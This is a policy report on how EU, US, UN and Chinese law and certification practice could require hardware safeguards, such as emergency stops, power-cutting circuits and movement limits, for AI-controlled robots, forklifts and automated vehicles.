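EU law makes machine safety standards binding only indirectly. It sets general safety requirements for every machine, and makers who follow certain standards can more easily show that they have met those requirements.

The current law is the Machinery Directive of 2006, which works through national legislation. On 20 January 2027 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace it and bind manufacturers directly in every member state. Older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give the date as 14 January, which the EU later corrected. The Regulation covers machines and the safety components sold for them. A factory that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. The Regulation excludes weapons, machines designed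 for the military or police, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories.

### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Annex III of the Regulation lists the essential health and safety requirements, most of which describe a result. For example, a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Annex III gives no PFHD, SIL or PL for this requirement, so a manufacturer could not tell from the law alone how reliable a protective stop has to be.

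Harmonised standards provide the technical detail for meeting the law's safety requirements. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, checks the result against the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. For example, a builder who designs a protective stop to PL d, as a cited standard specifies, doesn't have to justify separately that PL d is enough.

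The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard itself covers. ISO 13849-1, for instance, has no specific requirements for AI, so following it cannot show that a neural network detects people reliably. About 670 standards written for the old Directive were under review in April, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The Commission planned to attach restrictions to those that do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. It wants to carry over the vast majority, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, but at the time of the meeting it had not yet published its first decision citing standards under the Regulation.

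Governments can also challenge standards. At the same meeting, France objected to the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, citing rollover accidents. France also warned that the draft revision of ISO 12100, the standard for risk assessment, conflicts with the Regulation. The Regulation requires physical guards in certain places, while the draft would allow other solutions where guards are impractical. If ISO kept that wording, manufacturers who used those solutions could follow the standard and still break the law.

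### What a maker who ignores the standard must do

Harmonised standards are voluntary. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), manufacturers may use other technical solutions if they show in their technical file that the product meets the essential requirements.

Every maker must assess the risks, work out which requirements apply and document how the design meets them. Without a standard, the maker of a protective stop must also justify the failure rate it chose, the method of calculating it and the tests. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance, and applies the CE marking. It must keep the documentation for at least ten years, and authorities can demand the source code if they need it to check compliance. Each member state sets its own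 penalties, which may include criminal ones for serious infringements.

Depending on whether Annex I lists the product, a maker may also need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products independently.

| Place in Annex I | Examples | If the maker follows harmonised standards | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most robot arms and driverless trucks | Maker assesses the product itself | Maker assesses the product itself |
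| Part B | Light curtains, safety controllers | Maker may assess the product itself if the standards cover every relevant requirement | Notified body |
| Part A | Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" | Notified body | Notified body |

The standards therefore put more pressure on makers of protective devices than on makers of robots. A company that sells light curtains must follow the standards or pay for an outside assessment, but a company that sells robot arms can certify its own work without following any of them. It must then defend that work if an inspector asks or someone is hurt.

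These duties can also pass to a factory that modifies a machine. For example, a factory might connect a general-purpose AI model to a robot arm it bought years ago. If the manufacturer did not foresee this, and the new risk calls for protective devices that alter the safety control system, the factory has made a "substantial modification" and takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified robot. Updates that the manufacturer planned from the start do not count, but its original risk assessment has to cover them.

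### The rules for machines that learn

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, contains a rule that comes close to hardware-level enforcement and applies whether or not a machine uses AI. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A robot would break this rule if its AI could raise the robot's speed limit to a dangerous level. The maker may prevent such a change with a separate circuit or with software.

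Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy.

The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A steel stop or a safety-rated drive can enforce the movement space, which is easy to measure. The task is much harder to enforce because a limit switch cannot detect when an arm is doing the wrong job, as in Grover's knife experiment.

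Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure the data are kept for a year. These records would help an investigator find out why a forklift's network reported a clear path. But they are kept only to demonstrate conformity if a national authority asks for them, so the rule does not give an injured worker access to them.

Finally, it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. The Regulation does not explain what correcting means. It could mean stopping the machine, restoring an earlier version of the model or retraining it. These differ greatly in speed and difficulty.

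Provisions outside Section 1.2.1 require the risk assessment to cover hazards from the machine's intended evolution, as far as the maker can foresee them at the time of sale. They also require the machine, where relevant, to communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

Part A of Annex I requires outside assessment when a self-evolving system performs a safety function, whether the maker sells it separately or builds it into a machine. Recital 54 gives the reasons, which include the system's dependence on data and its opacity. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, 2026) records the notified bodies' agreement to assess only the built-in system, not the complete machine. For a forklift, the assessor will still need to know the truck's speed and braking distance, because they determine how early the system has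 to detect someone.

Part A does not cover AI that only controls movement. If a model steers the truck but a certified laser scanner handles emergency braking, the maker does not need a notified body to assess the model. Makers therefore have an incentive to keep AI out of the safety function.

### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most neural networks in machines learn during development and then stay fixed. The forklift's person detector, for example, might train on a million images and run unchanged for years. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", and people disagree about whether the term covers a network that no longer learns.

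On the narrow reading, a frozen network does not have self-evolving behaviour. Part A refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", which suggests that machine learning alone is not enough. *Control systems in the new regulation*, part of the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, treats the two as separate properties. Recital 55 also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a frozen network can no longer do either. The Machinery Regulation lacks the wording that brings frozen networks under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The AI Act's definition, as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment.

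On the broad reading, a network counts as self-evolving if it learned its behaviour, whenever the learning took place. Intertek (2025) applies this reading to pre-trained networks with fixed parameters. Intertek is a testing company and would gain from more compulsory assessments, though the reasons in Recital 54 support its view, since frozen networks also depend on data and are opaque. The exemption in Recital 55 also requires the software to be "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the rules inside a neural network.

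Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, the broad one better serves the purpose of requiring an assessor. An assessor is needed because nobody can read a network's rules. Freezing the network prevents the machine from changing after it has been tested, but it does not make those rules readable.

The broad and narrow readings sometimes lead to the same result. If a company sells the frozen detector separately as a protective device, it falls under Part B, which lists devices that detect people. Unless harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements for such a network, the company needs a notified body under either reading. But if the forklift maker builds the network into its own truck, it needs a notified body for that system under the broad reading and can probably assess the system without one under the narrow reading. The frozen network would also be exempt from the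 three duties in Section 1.2.1 under the narrow reading.

The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation, and IBF Solutions expects it in the fourth quarter of 2026. The guide could determine what most companies do, but it will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Regulation. Until then, a cautious manufacturer that uses a frozen neural network in a safety function should plan for assessment by a notified body.

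### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

The AI Act of 2024 sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI. This category includes any AI system that is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, if that product requires third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the first kind with a vision system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell. AI that times a lift's doors is an example of the second, because its failure could injure someone even if its purpose is efficiency. The Machinery Regulation's definition is narrower and covers only components that are sold separately, have a safety purpose and are not necessary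 for the machine to work.

Under the draft guidelines, every product category in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation meets the second condition, including those in Part B, whose manufacturers may assess their own products if they follow standards. Annex I does not include ordinary robot arms. If a general-purpose model controls such an arm while a conventional light curtain and safety controller protect people, the model is not high-risk under this route, even if it controls the arm badly. The dispute over machinery and the AI Act is therefore mainly about AI used in safety functions.

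Until July 2026, machinery was in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, which lists products that are directly subject to the Act's high-risk requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved it to Section B. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later. Section B products can still contain high-risk AI, but only a few of the Act's articles apply to them, and these exclude the requirements for the AI's design. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the Machinery Regulation is now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

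To replace the requirements that no longer apply directly, the Commission must write AI requirements into Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. It does so by delegated act, a law that the Commission adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on these matters:

- risk management, training data and technical documentation
- logging, information for users and human oversight
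- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act's. The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object and can extend this by another two, so the Commission should deliver the text by early April 2028 to allow for a full extension. Makers will need it much earlier to redesign and retest their products. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to gain the presumption of conformity.

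The new requirements will cover only AI that is high-risk under the AI Act, so the dispute about frozen networks also affects their scope. On the narrow reading, a frozen network built into a forklift does not trigger third-party assessment, so it would not be high-risk and the delegated act would not apply to it.

### The case for one law and the case against

Supporters of the move want to avoid regulating the same machine twice. Without it, the maker of a machine-learning system that detects people would have faced two definitions of a safety component and two sets of requirements and standards. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to Recital 27, and few employ specialists in AI law. Recital 42 of the amending regulation gives overlap and the particular nature of the sector as reasons for a single framework.

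The overlap was smaller than this suggests. Recital 37 of the same regulation describes the AI Act as adding to product laws "without duplicating them" and cites provisions that let companies handle AI risks within their existing risk and quality systems. The notified bodies had also agreed on a way to check AI Act requirements during a machinery assessment without a full second designation.

For products that stay in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the amending regulation lets the Commission set aside individual AI Act requirements where the product's own law gives equal or better protection. Lawmakers could have used this milder method for machinery, which would have kept each AI Act requirement in force until the Commission had identified an equivalent. Instead, they took machinery out of Section A first and left the equivalent requirements to be added later. According to KAN's *Digital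 Omnibus on AI*, the machinery amendment came at short notice and long remained contentious.

Trade unions opposed it, arguing that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific duties equivalent to those in the AI Act. If they are right, the protection of people who work beside these machines depends on a text the Commission has not yet written.

### Checking the unions' claim

The table lists the AI Act's main duties beside the closest ones in the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act duties come from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text.

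| AI Act | Machinery Regulation | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | Assess risks before sale, including foreseeable evolution | Partial |
| Use relevant and representative training data | No such duty | None |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Keep data on safety decisions for a year | Close |
| Enable human oversight, including a way to stop the system | Keep the machine correctable at all times; supervise autonomous mobile machines remotely | Close |
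| Declare accuracy; withstand errors and attacks | Prevent faults, errors and foreseeable attacks from creating hazards | Partial |
| Run a quality management system | Only if the maker chooses assessment by full quality assurance | Partial |
| Monitor performance after sale | Test samples and register complaints where appropriate | Weak |
| Report serious incidents | Report products that present a risk and break the rules | Weak |

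Annex III does contain AI-specific duties, so the unions' claim, taken literally, is wrong. One of these duties, that a machine must stay within its task and movement space, applies more widely than the AI Act's high-risk rules because it covers any self-evolving controller, including one that performs no safety function.

But the unions are right about some of the most important duties. A person detector's mistakes come largely from its training data, and Annex III of the Machinery Regulation has no rule on the quality of that data. The regulation's reporting duty is also weaker. If a forklift seriously injures someone in a wheelchair because its network did not recognise the person, the AI Act would require the network's provider to report the incident. Under the Machinery Regulation, the forklift's maker must report it only if it has reason to believe that the forklift does not comply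 with the rules. A maker who thinks the network performed as specified might therefore not report the injury.

The claim is much stronger if "self-evolving" is read narrowly. Frozen networks, the most common kind of AI in machines, would then be subject only to the general rules, not to the duties to record decisions, stay within a defined space and remain correctable.

The same regulation postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for all such products by a year, to August 2028, so the move itself causes no gap before then. With or without the move, only the Machinery Regulation would have applied to learned safety functions in machines for just over 18 months from January 2027. But the move adds the risk that the Commission will be late or will write weaker rules. If it is late, the AI Act's requirements do not automatically apply to machinery again. Delay is a real risk, because late standards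 were one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

### Does any of this require hardware?

Some parts of Annex III do require hardware, but they apply to machines in general. Moving transmission parts that could injure people, such as belts and gears, must have fixed or interlocked guards, and the Regulation defines a guard as a physical barrier. Most machines need an emergency stop device. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to its actuators, the parts that produce movement. These safeguards can also protect people from an AI's mistakes, as long as the AI cannot override them.

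The AI-specific duties require a result and let the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. The Regulation allows a safety component to be "physical or digital", and its list of examples includes software that ensures safety functions. A manufacturer could keep a robot within its movement space with a steel stop, a safety-rated drive or a program on the same computer as the AI. A manufacturer that uses the program must show that no hardware fault or logic error on that computer can create a hazard. A separate device makes this much easier to show, so hardware has a practical advantage.

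Walking robots show how much the law leaves open. Annex III requires machines to be stable enough not to fall, and a power failure must not create a hazard. A humanoid standing among people meets neither requirement if it collapses when its battery fails. The robot may keep its motors powered during an operational stop, as long as the stop is monitored. For the battery failure, the maker could invoke the general principle in Annex III that if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker must come as close to it as possible. A maker could argue today that good balance software is as close as anyone can get. If another company showed that a humanoid can reliably kneel before a hardware timer cuts the power, that argument would be much weaker, even with no change in the law.

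The Commission could also add walking robots to Annex I by delegated act if it found that they present a serious inherent risk. A lack of harmonised standards would then be enough to place them in Part A, which would require a notified body to examine the robot or approve and monitor the maker's quality system. The maker could still try to satisfy that body with safeguards implemented in software.

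The delegated act due by 2028 is poorly suited to imposing a hardware requirement, because it has to reflect the AI Act, which accepts a stop button "or a similar procedure". A harmonised standard could specify a separate power-cutting circuit. Makers would have a strong incentive to install one but could still choose another solution. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend Annex III themselves to make the circuit compulsory for every walking robot. The Commission must report by 20 July 2028 on how well Annex III works and can propose amendments with that report.

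## Routes to binding rules in the United States, China and international vehicle law

The EU keeps most engineering detail out of its machinery law and encourages makers to follow standards. The United States, China and the countries that share UN vehicle rules rely on four other techniques. These techniques differ in who writes the technical requirement, when anyone checks the product, and how easily a government could require a particular piece of hardware. A useful test case is the circuit described earlier, which cuts power to a factory humanoid's motors if the robot has not sat down within five seconds of a stop command.

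### Four legal techniques

Under incorporation by reference, a regulation names a private standard, and the standard's text becomes part of the regulation. In 2026, for example, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety agency, proposed to update two of its rules by incorporating SAE International standards for windscreen systems, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. A US regulation has to name the edition of the standard, so a newer edition isn't binding until the agency amends the rule.

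Under self-certification, the law sets a performance rule, such as a maximum stopping distance. The maker tests its own product and declares that it complies. The agency checks products already on sale and can order a recall if they don't meet the rule.

Under type approval, an authority examines a sample product and its documents before sale, and its approval covers every unit of that type.

A compulsory national standard is a technical standard that the government itself issues. Nobody may legally sell a product that fails it.

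| Technique | Who writes the technical text | Who checks the product | How the humanoid's circuit could become compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation by reference | A private standards body | Whoever enforces the regulation | The standard requires the circuit, and the agency adopts that edition |
| Self-certification | The agency | The maker before sale, the agency afterwards | The agency sets a test that a robot without such a circuit fails |
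| Type approval | Governments | An authority before sale | The rules name the circuit, or the authority rejects robots that lack it |
| Compulsory national standard | A committee working for a ministry | Market regulators | The standard names the circuit |

A performance rule can require hardware without specifying it. For example, an agency could freeze a humanoid robot's main computer, press the stop button and check whether the motors have lost power five seconds later. The robot could not pass this test by relying on a program on the frozen computer, but it could pass if a second computer cut the power. That second computer would count as hardware-level enforcement as long as the AI could not change its software.

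### Robots at work in the United States

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has no regulation specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and locking off power during maintenance apply to them. For most other robot hazards, it relies on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

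To defend a citation under the General Duty Clause, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. The non-binding American robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, is good evidence of which hazards the industry recognises and which ways of reducing them it considers feasible.

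Suppose A3, the robot trade association, added a requirement for the humanoid safety circuit to R15.08, its standard for mobile robots. If a humanoid without the circuit then fell on a worker, OSHA could cite the factory under the general duty clause and point to the standard. The factory could reply that its fence protected people just as well, because the clause does not prescribe a method. The clause also binds employers, not robot makers, who would be affected only if customers refused to buy robots without the circuit.

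A specific regulation would be firmer, but OSHA would have to publish a proposal naming the exact edition of the standard and show that workers face a significant risk and that industry can afford the remedy. It would also have to take comments, hold a hearing if someone asked for one, and defend the final rule in court. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard. In its first two years OSHA could adopt existing consensus standards without this procedure, and its rule on mechanical power presses still derives from a 1971 standard. A rule that incorporated today's robot standards could also become outdated.

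### Robots in the home

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) could regulate a humanoid sold for housework. Companies must tell the CPSC promptly when they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the agency can order a recall. It can also issue safety rules, unless a voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and most makers would follow it. These rules may set performance requirements and require warnings, but they may not dictate a design.

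A performance requirement can in practice require certain hardware without naming it, as the CPSC's proposed rule for table saws shows. The CPSC opened the rulemaking in 2011 and in 2017 proposed that a saw must limit the cut to 3.5 mm when a probe standing in for a finger touches the spinning blade. To meet that limit, the blade has to stop or drop away within milliseconds, so in practice a saw needs a sensor and a fast mechanism. Makers objected to the cost and to one company's patents on the technology. The CPSC was still revising the proposal in 2023. A rule for humanoid robots that only one supplier's safety controller could satisfy would face the same objection.

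Garage doors are a more encouraging precedent. In 1990, after automatic doors had crushed children, Congress made part of a private standard, UL 325, mandatory for garage door openers. New openers must reverse when the door hits something, and since 1993 they have also needed a second safeguard, usually a light beam across the opening. When UL revises the relevant part of the standard, the revision becomes part of the federal rule unless the CPSC objects, so the rule does not stay tied to an outdated edition.

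Congress could treat home humanoids the same way, which seems the quickest American route to requiring safety hardware in them. But Congress would need a suitable clause to adopt, and no standard contains one yet.

### Cars: performance rules and recalls

NHTSA issues the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which are binding regulations. The law requires them to be objective, so each needs a test with a clear result. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA buys and tests some of them. It can order a recall if a vehicle fails or has a safety defect that no standard covers. This power covers faulty driving software even without a rule about AI, but NHTSA usually uses it only after something has gone wrong on the road. The remedy is often a software update, which adds no independent safeguard.

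FMVSS No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking in light vehicles, and NHTSA plans to change its start date and tests, according to Sidley. The standard does not require the braking to be independent of AI, so a carmaker may use a neural network to decide when to brake. To require hardware-level enforcement, NHTSA could write a test that switches off the driving computer at a set speed and measures how far the car travels before it stops.

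NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announces a plan to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system can drive. FMVSS No. 135 requires a foot-operated pedal for the service brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*. The plan would keep stopping-distance requirements, according to Just Auto. The comment period ran until 27 July 2026.

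The argument for the change is that a vehicle with no driver's seat has no driver to use the brake pedal, and a passenger who pressed it by accident could cause a crash. But a pedal also lets a person brake independently of the driving software. NHTSA could keep that benefit by requiring a passenger stop control that works when the driving computer has failed. The control could stop the car gradually, which would make accidental use less dangerous.

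Just Auto also reports that NHTSA is developing safety performance rules for automated vehicles in real traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which catalogues UN vehicle documents, the agency is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and remote assistance.

### Bills in Congress and a deleted clause in Montana

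The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390), which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) mentions no hardware requirement in its short summary of the bill. If the bill displaced state law on vehicle safety, a state could no longer require a separate braking circuit. The Chip Security Act would require technical measures, but these concern the location of exported AI chips and could be implemented in software or hardware.

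Montana dropped a shutdown requirement from its Right to Compute Act of 2025, which covers critical infrastructure that AI controls at least in part. The bill as introduced required the deployer, the organisation using the AI, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. An early version of the bill (Montana Legislature, 2025) also required deployers to test a policy for running the facility without the AI and review it every year.

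The final text of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only that the deployer "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The Act sets no deadline for writing the policy and does not require anyone to test it or review it annually. It also applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which it does not define.

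The deleted clause would not have guaranteed hardware-level enforcement either, because a power company could have met it with a menu option on the AI's own computer, which might fail along with the AI. A stronger clause would have required the shutdown to work even when that computer does not respond. Cutting off an AI that balances a power grid can also cause harm, so the early version required deployers to consider the disruption from a shutdown.

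The rest of the Act may make it harder to impose hardware rules later. It requires state and local restrictions on the private use of "computational resources", which include hardware, to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If a Montana city required a cut-off circuit in a data centre, the owner could argue that the rule restricts lawful computing. The city could reply that protecting life is a compelling interest, but it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would be enough. The Act doesn't bind the federal government, and a later Montana legislature could still require the circuit by statute.

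### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries with self-certification. The United States and China take part only in the 1998 agreement.

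Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives an expected date of about a month after the vote, which is wrong for this regulation, as it was not yet in force in early December.

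Each party decides how to use the global regulation in national law, so it doesn't take effect automatically. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the regulation into its own rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

Neither text prescribes a fixed hardware design. Sidley's account of the January draft and UN News's account of the adopted rules describe the main duties:

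- The maker runs a safety management system from development through to operation on the road, and auditors check it.
- It defines the conditions in which the system may drive, such as road types, speeds and weather.
- It presents a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It monitors vehicles in service and reports safety-relevant events to the authorities.
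- Each vehicle stores data about its automated driving.

The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, but the January draft set no numerical performance limits. This lets makers of a fast-changing technology use better safeguards without waiting for an amendment, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the judgement of whoever reviews the safety case.

Under such rules, a manufacturer can use a hardware safeguard as evidence that its vehicle is safe. Suppose the maker of a driverless taxi has to show that the car will stop if its driving model freezes. It could install a separate brake controller that stops the car when signals from the driving computer cease, and add the controller's failure rate and test results to the safety case. If it relied instead on a program running on the driving computer, the approval authority could ask what happens when that computer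 fails, and refuse approval without a good answer. The controller would become compulsory for that taxi, but not for a competitor's.

Mutual recognition weakens this check. Once one authority accepts the argument, other countries applying the regulation generally have to accept the approval, so a maker may apply where it expects the easiest review. At a meeting in January, Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft would also apply to authorities that receive an approval. The United Kingdom's representative replied that the provision concerned only authorities that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A series of workshops on applying the rules began in October and may reduce the differences between authorities.

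A country that wanted to require the separate brake controller everywhere would submit an amendment to the working group on automated driving. If the group and its parent committee agreed, WP.29 would vote, and another six-month objection period would follow. An amendment adopted in June 2027 could therefore apply from about the start of 2028.

Several proposals already before the experts are relevant to such an amendment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan wants to examine "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may be unable to find out why such a model caused a crash. This strengthens the case for a separate safeguard. The Netherlands proposes instead to regulate how companies manage AI, without product-specific AI tests or a new approval for each model update. Manufacturers would have less work, but a well-managed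 company can still train a model that fails to detect a pedestrian.

The United Kingdom has proposed common definitions for remote support, including "remote termination", which disables automated driving until someone lifts the order. It suggests adding no new requirements at first. If the group later adds some, it could require the termination command to reach the brakes by a path the driving model cannot block. Such a path would need strong security, because an attacker who controlled it could stop a whole fleet at once.

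### China's humanoid standards

China has published a large plan for humanoid standards, but none of the humanoid standards it had approved by October 2026 is compulsory. On 28 February a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released the *Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence (2026 Edition)*. More than 120 research institutes, companies and industrial users took part, according to the Henan provincial government's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026).

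China's national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence has six parts: common foundations, intelligence and computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. It is a plan for which standards to write, so including a subject, even under safety, does not create binding requirements. The committee will next develop industry standards, according to Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). Industry standards are voluntary under Chinese law.

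The first six national standards for humanoid robots followed in the autumn. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the State Administration for Market Regulation approved them and that they take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general rules, perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. Robot makers including Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi helped write the perception standard. Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) describes all six as "recommended". The "/T" in their number, GB/T 48317, also indicates this, since compulsory standards have the prefix GB alone.

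The same distinction appears in the plan numbers of projects still in progress. *China's First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, lists nine national projects on embodied AI whose plan numbers contain a Z, the letter for guidance documents. Compulsory projects have a Q. The humanoid standards that MIIT proposed in August include some on safety governance and some on unique identifiers for robots, which could help a regulator trace a dangerous robot but would not stop it.

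Recommended standards can still bind a company under Chinese law if it publicly declares that its product meets them.

In China, a compulsory standard starts with a government plan. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), issued on 27 June, lists plans for 29 compulsory standards. They cover products such as woodworking saws and powered wheelchairs, as well as security requirements for applications of AI agents, but not humanoids. The agent standard is scheduled to take 18 months, until late December 2027. China's internet regulator is in charge of it, and the drafters include China Mobile and the national computer emergency response centre, which suggests a focus on cybersecurity. Nothing in the notice indicates a hardware requirement.

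To make the humanoid circuit compulsory in China, MIIT would propose a project, and the Standardization Administration would assign a committee, drafters and a deadline. The committee would write the requirement and a test for it, publish a draft for comment and revise it. The State Council or a body it authorises would then approve the text. After any transition period, it would be illegal to make, import or sell a humanoid without the circuit.

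The projects in the June notice have schedules of 8 to 18 months, so China could probably require the circuit years before OSHA could. Doing so risks fixing a design before anyone has good evidence about how humanoids fall. If the five-second limit were too short for a heavy robot to sit down, every maker would have to build robots that collapse.

A Chinese requirement could also affect robots elsewhere. Xinhua, citing MIIT, reports that China has developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. Makers might find it cheaper to build one version for all markets, but they could also leave the circuit out of exported robots, and buyers in countries without such a rule would then have to ask for it.

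## How hardware enforcement would be certified

Once a law or a customer requires a hardware limit, someone has to show that the product meets the requirement, a procedure known in law as conformity assessment. Much of this procedure already exists for hardware limits, because a circuit that stops a motor is no harder to test when an AI commands the motor. Certifying a robot for tasks nobody listed in advance is harder, as is deciding whether a certificate still holds after the AI model changes.

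### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Most machine makers in the EU assess their own products, and only certain listed products need an outside assessor, called a notified body. The EU's Machinery Regulation bars notified bodies from designing, selling or advising on the machines they assess. They also may not tie their managers' or assessors' pay to the number of assessments or the results. But the maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so the maker has a reason to look for a lenient one. To limit this, the maker must declare that it has not applied to any other notified body, and each body must tell the others which certificates it has refused.

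In the United States, OSHA requires approval by a nationally recognised testing laboratory (NRTL) for many products used at work, most of them electrical. An NRTL is a private organisation that OSHA has recognised for particular test standards. It tests a sample, licenses its mark to the maker and inspects the factory. The requirement is mainly about fire and electric shock, so depending on which standard the laboratory used, a robot can carry an NRTL mark without anyone having tested its speed limit.

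OSHA audits the NRTLs itself. In Europe, national accreditation bodies check the competence of most notified bodies. DTI's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* gives a Danish example. DANAK has accredited DTI's certification body, Dancert, and the Danish Safety Technology Authority has designated it. A member state may also designate an unaccredited body, but then the Commission and the other member states have two months to object instead of two weeks.

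European Accreditation lists AI-powered safety functions among the new subjects for judging a notified body's competence. Few bodies seem to have this competence so far, since DTI describes itself as one of the few in Europe approved to examine such functions. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect laboratories that test materials and locks to evaluate AI-driven robots. Their objection is strong for a neural network that detects people but much weaker for a hardware limit, because testing laboratories have decades of experience with sensors and contactors.

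NVIDIA also runs a laboratory that helps its partners prepare for third-party certification (NVIDIA, 2026). This may save robot makers time, but NVIDIA sells the computers and software that the laboratory would inspect, so its approval could not replace approval from an independent laboratory.

### Components, machines and workplaces

A component certificate covers one part under stated conditions. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has issued one under the new Regulation for Pilz's PNOZmulti 2, a conventional safety controller. The controller meets the requirements only if the specifications in the current test report are fulfilled. The report also lists the components the certificate covers.

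A machine certificate also has to cover how the parts work together. In 2023 the German company Agile Robots obtained a certificate for a software library that limits a robot's force and detects collisions (Agile Robots, 2023), and later a separate one for a complete arm, the Yu 5 Industrial. Agile Robots says TÜV SÜD's robot certification includes checking that all systems interact correctly.

Neither kind of certificate covers a particular factory. An integrator who combines an arm, a gripper and a conveyor has built a new machine under EU law, and must assess the whole machine and sign a declaration for it. At this stage, someone measures the contact forces with the real gripper and works out how far from the machine the light curtain has to be.

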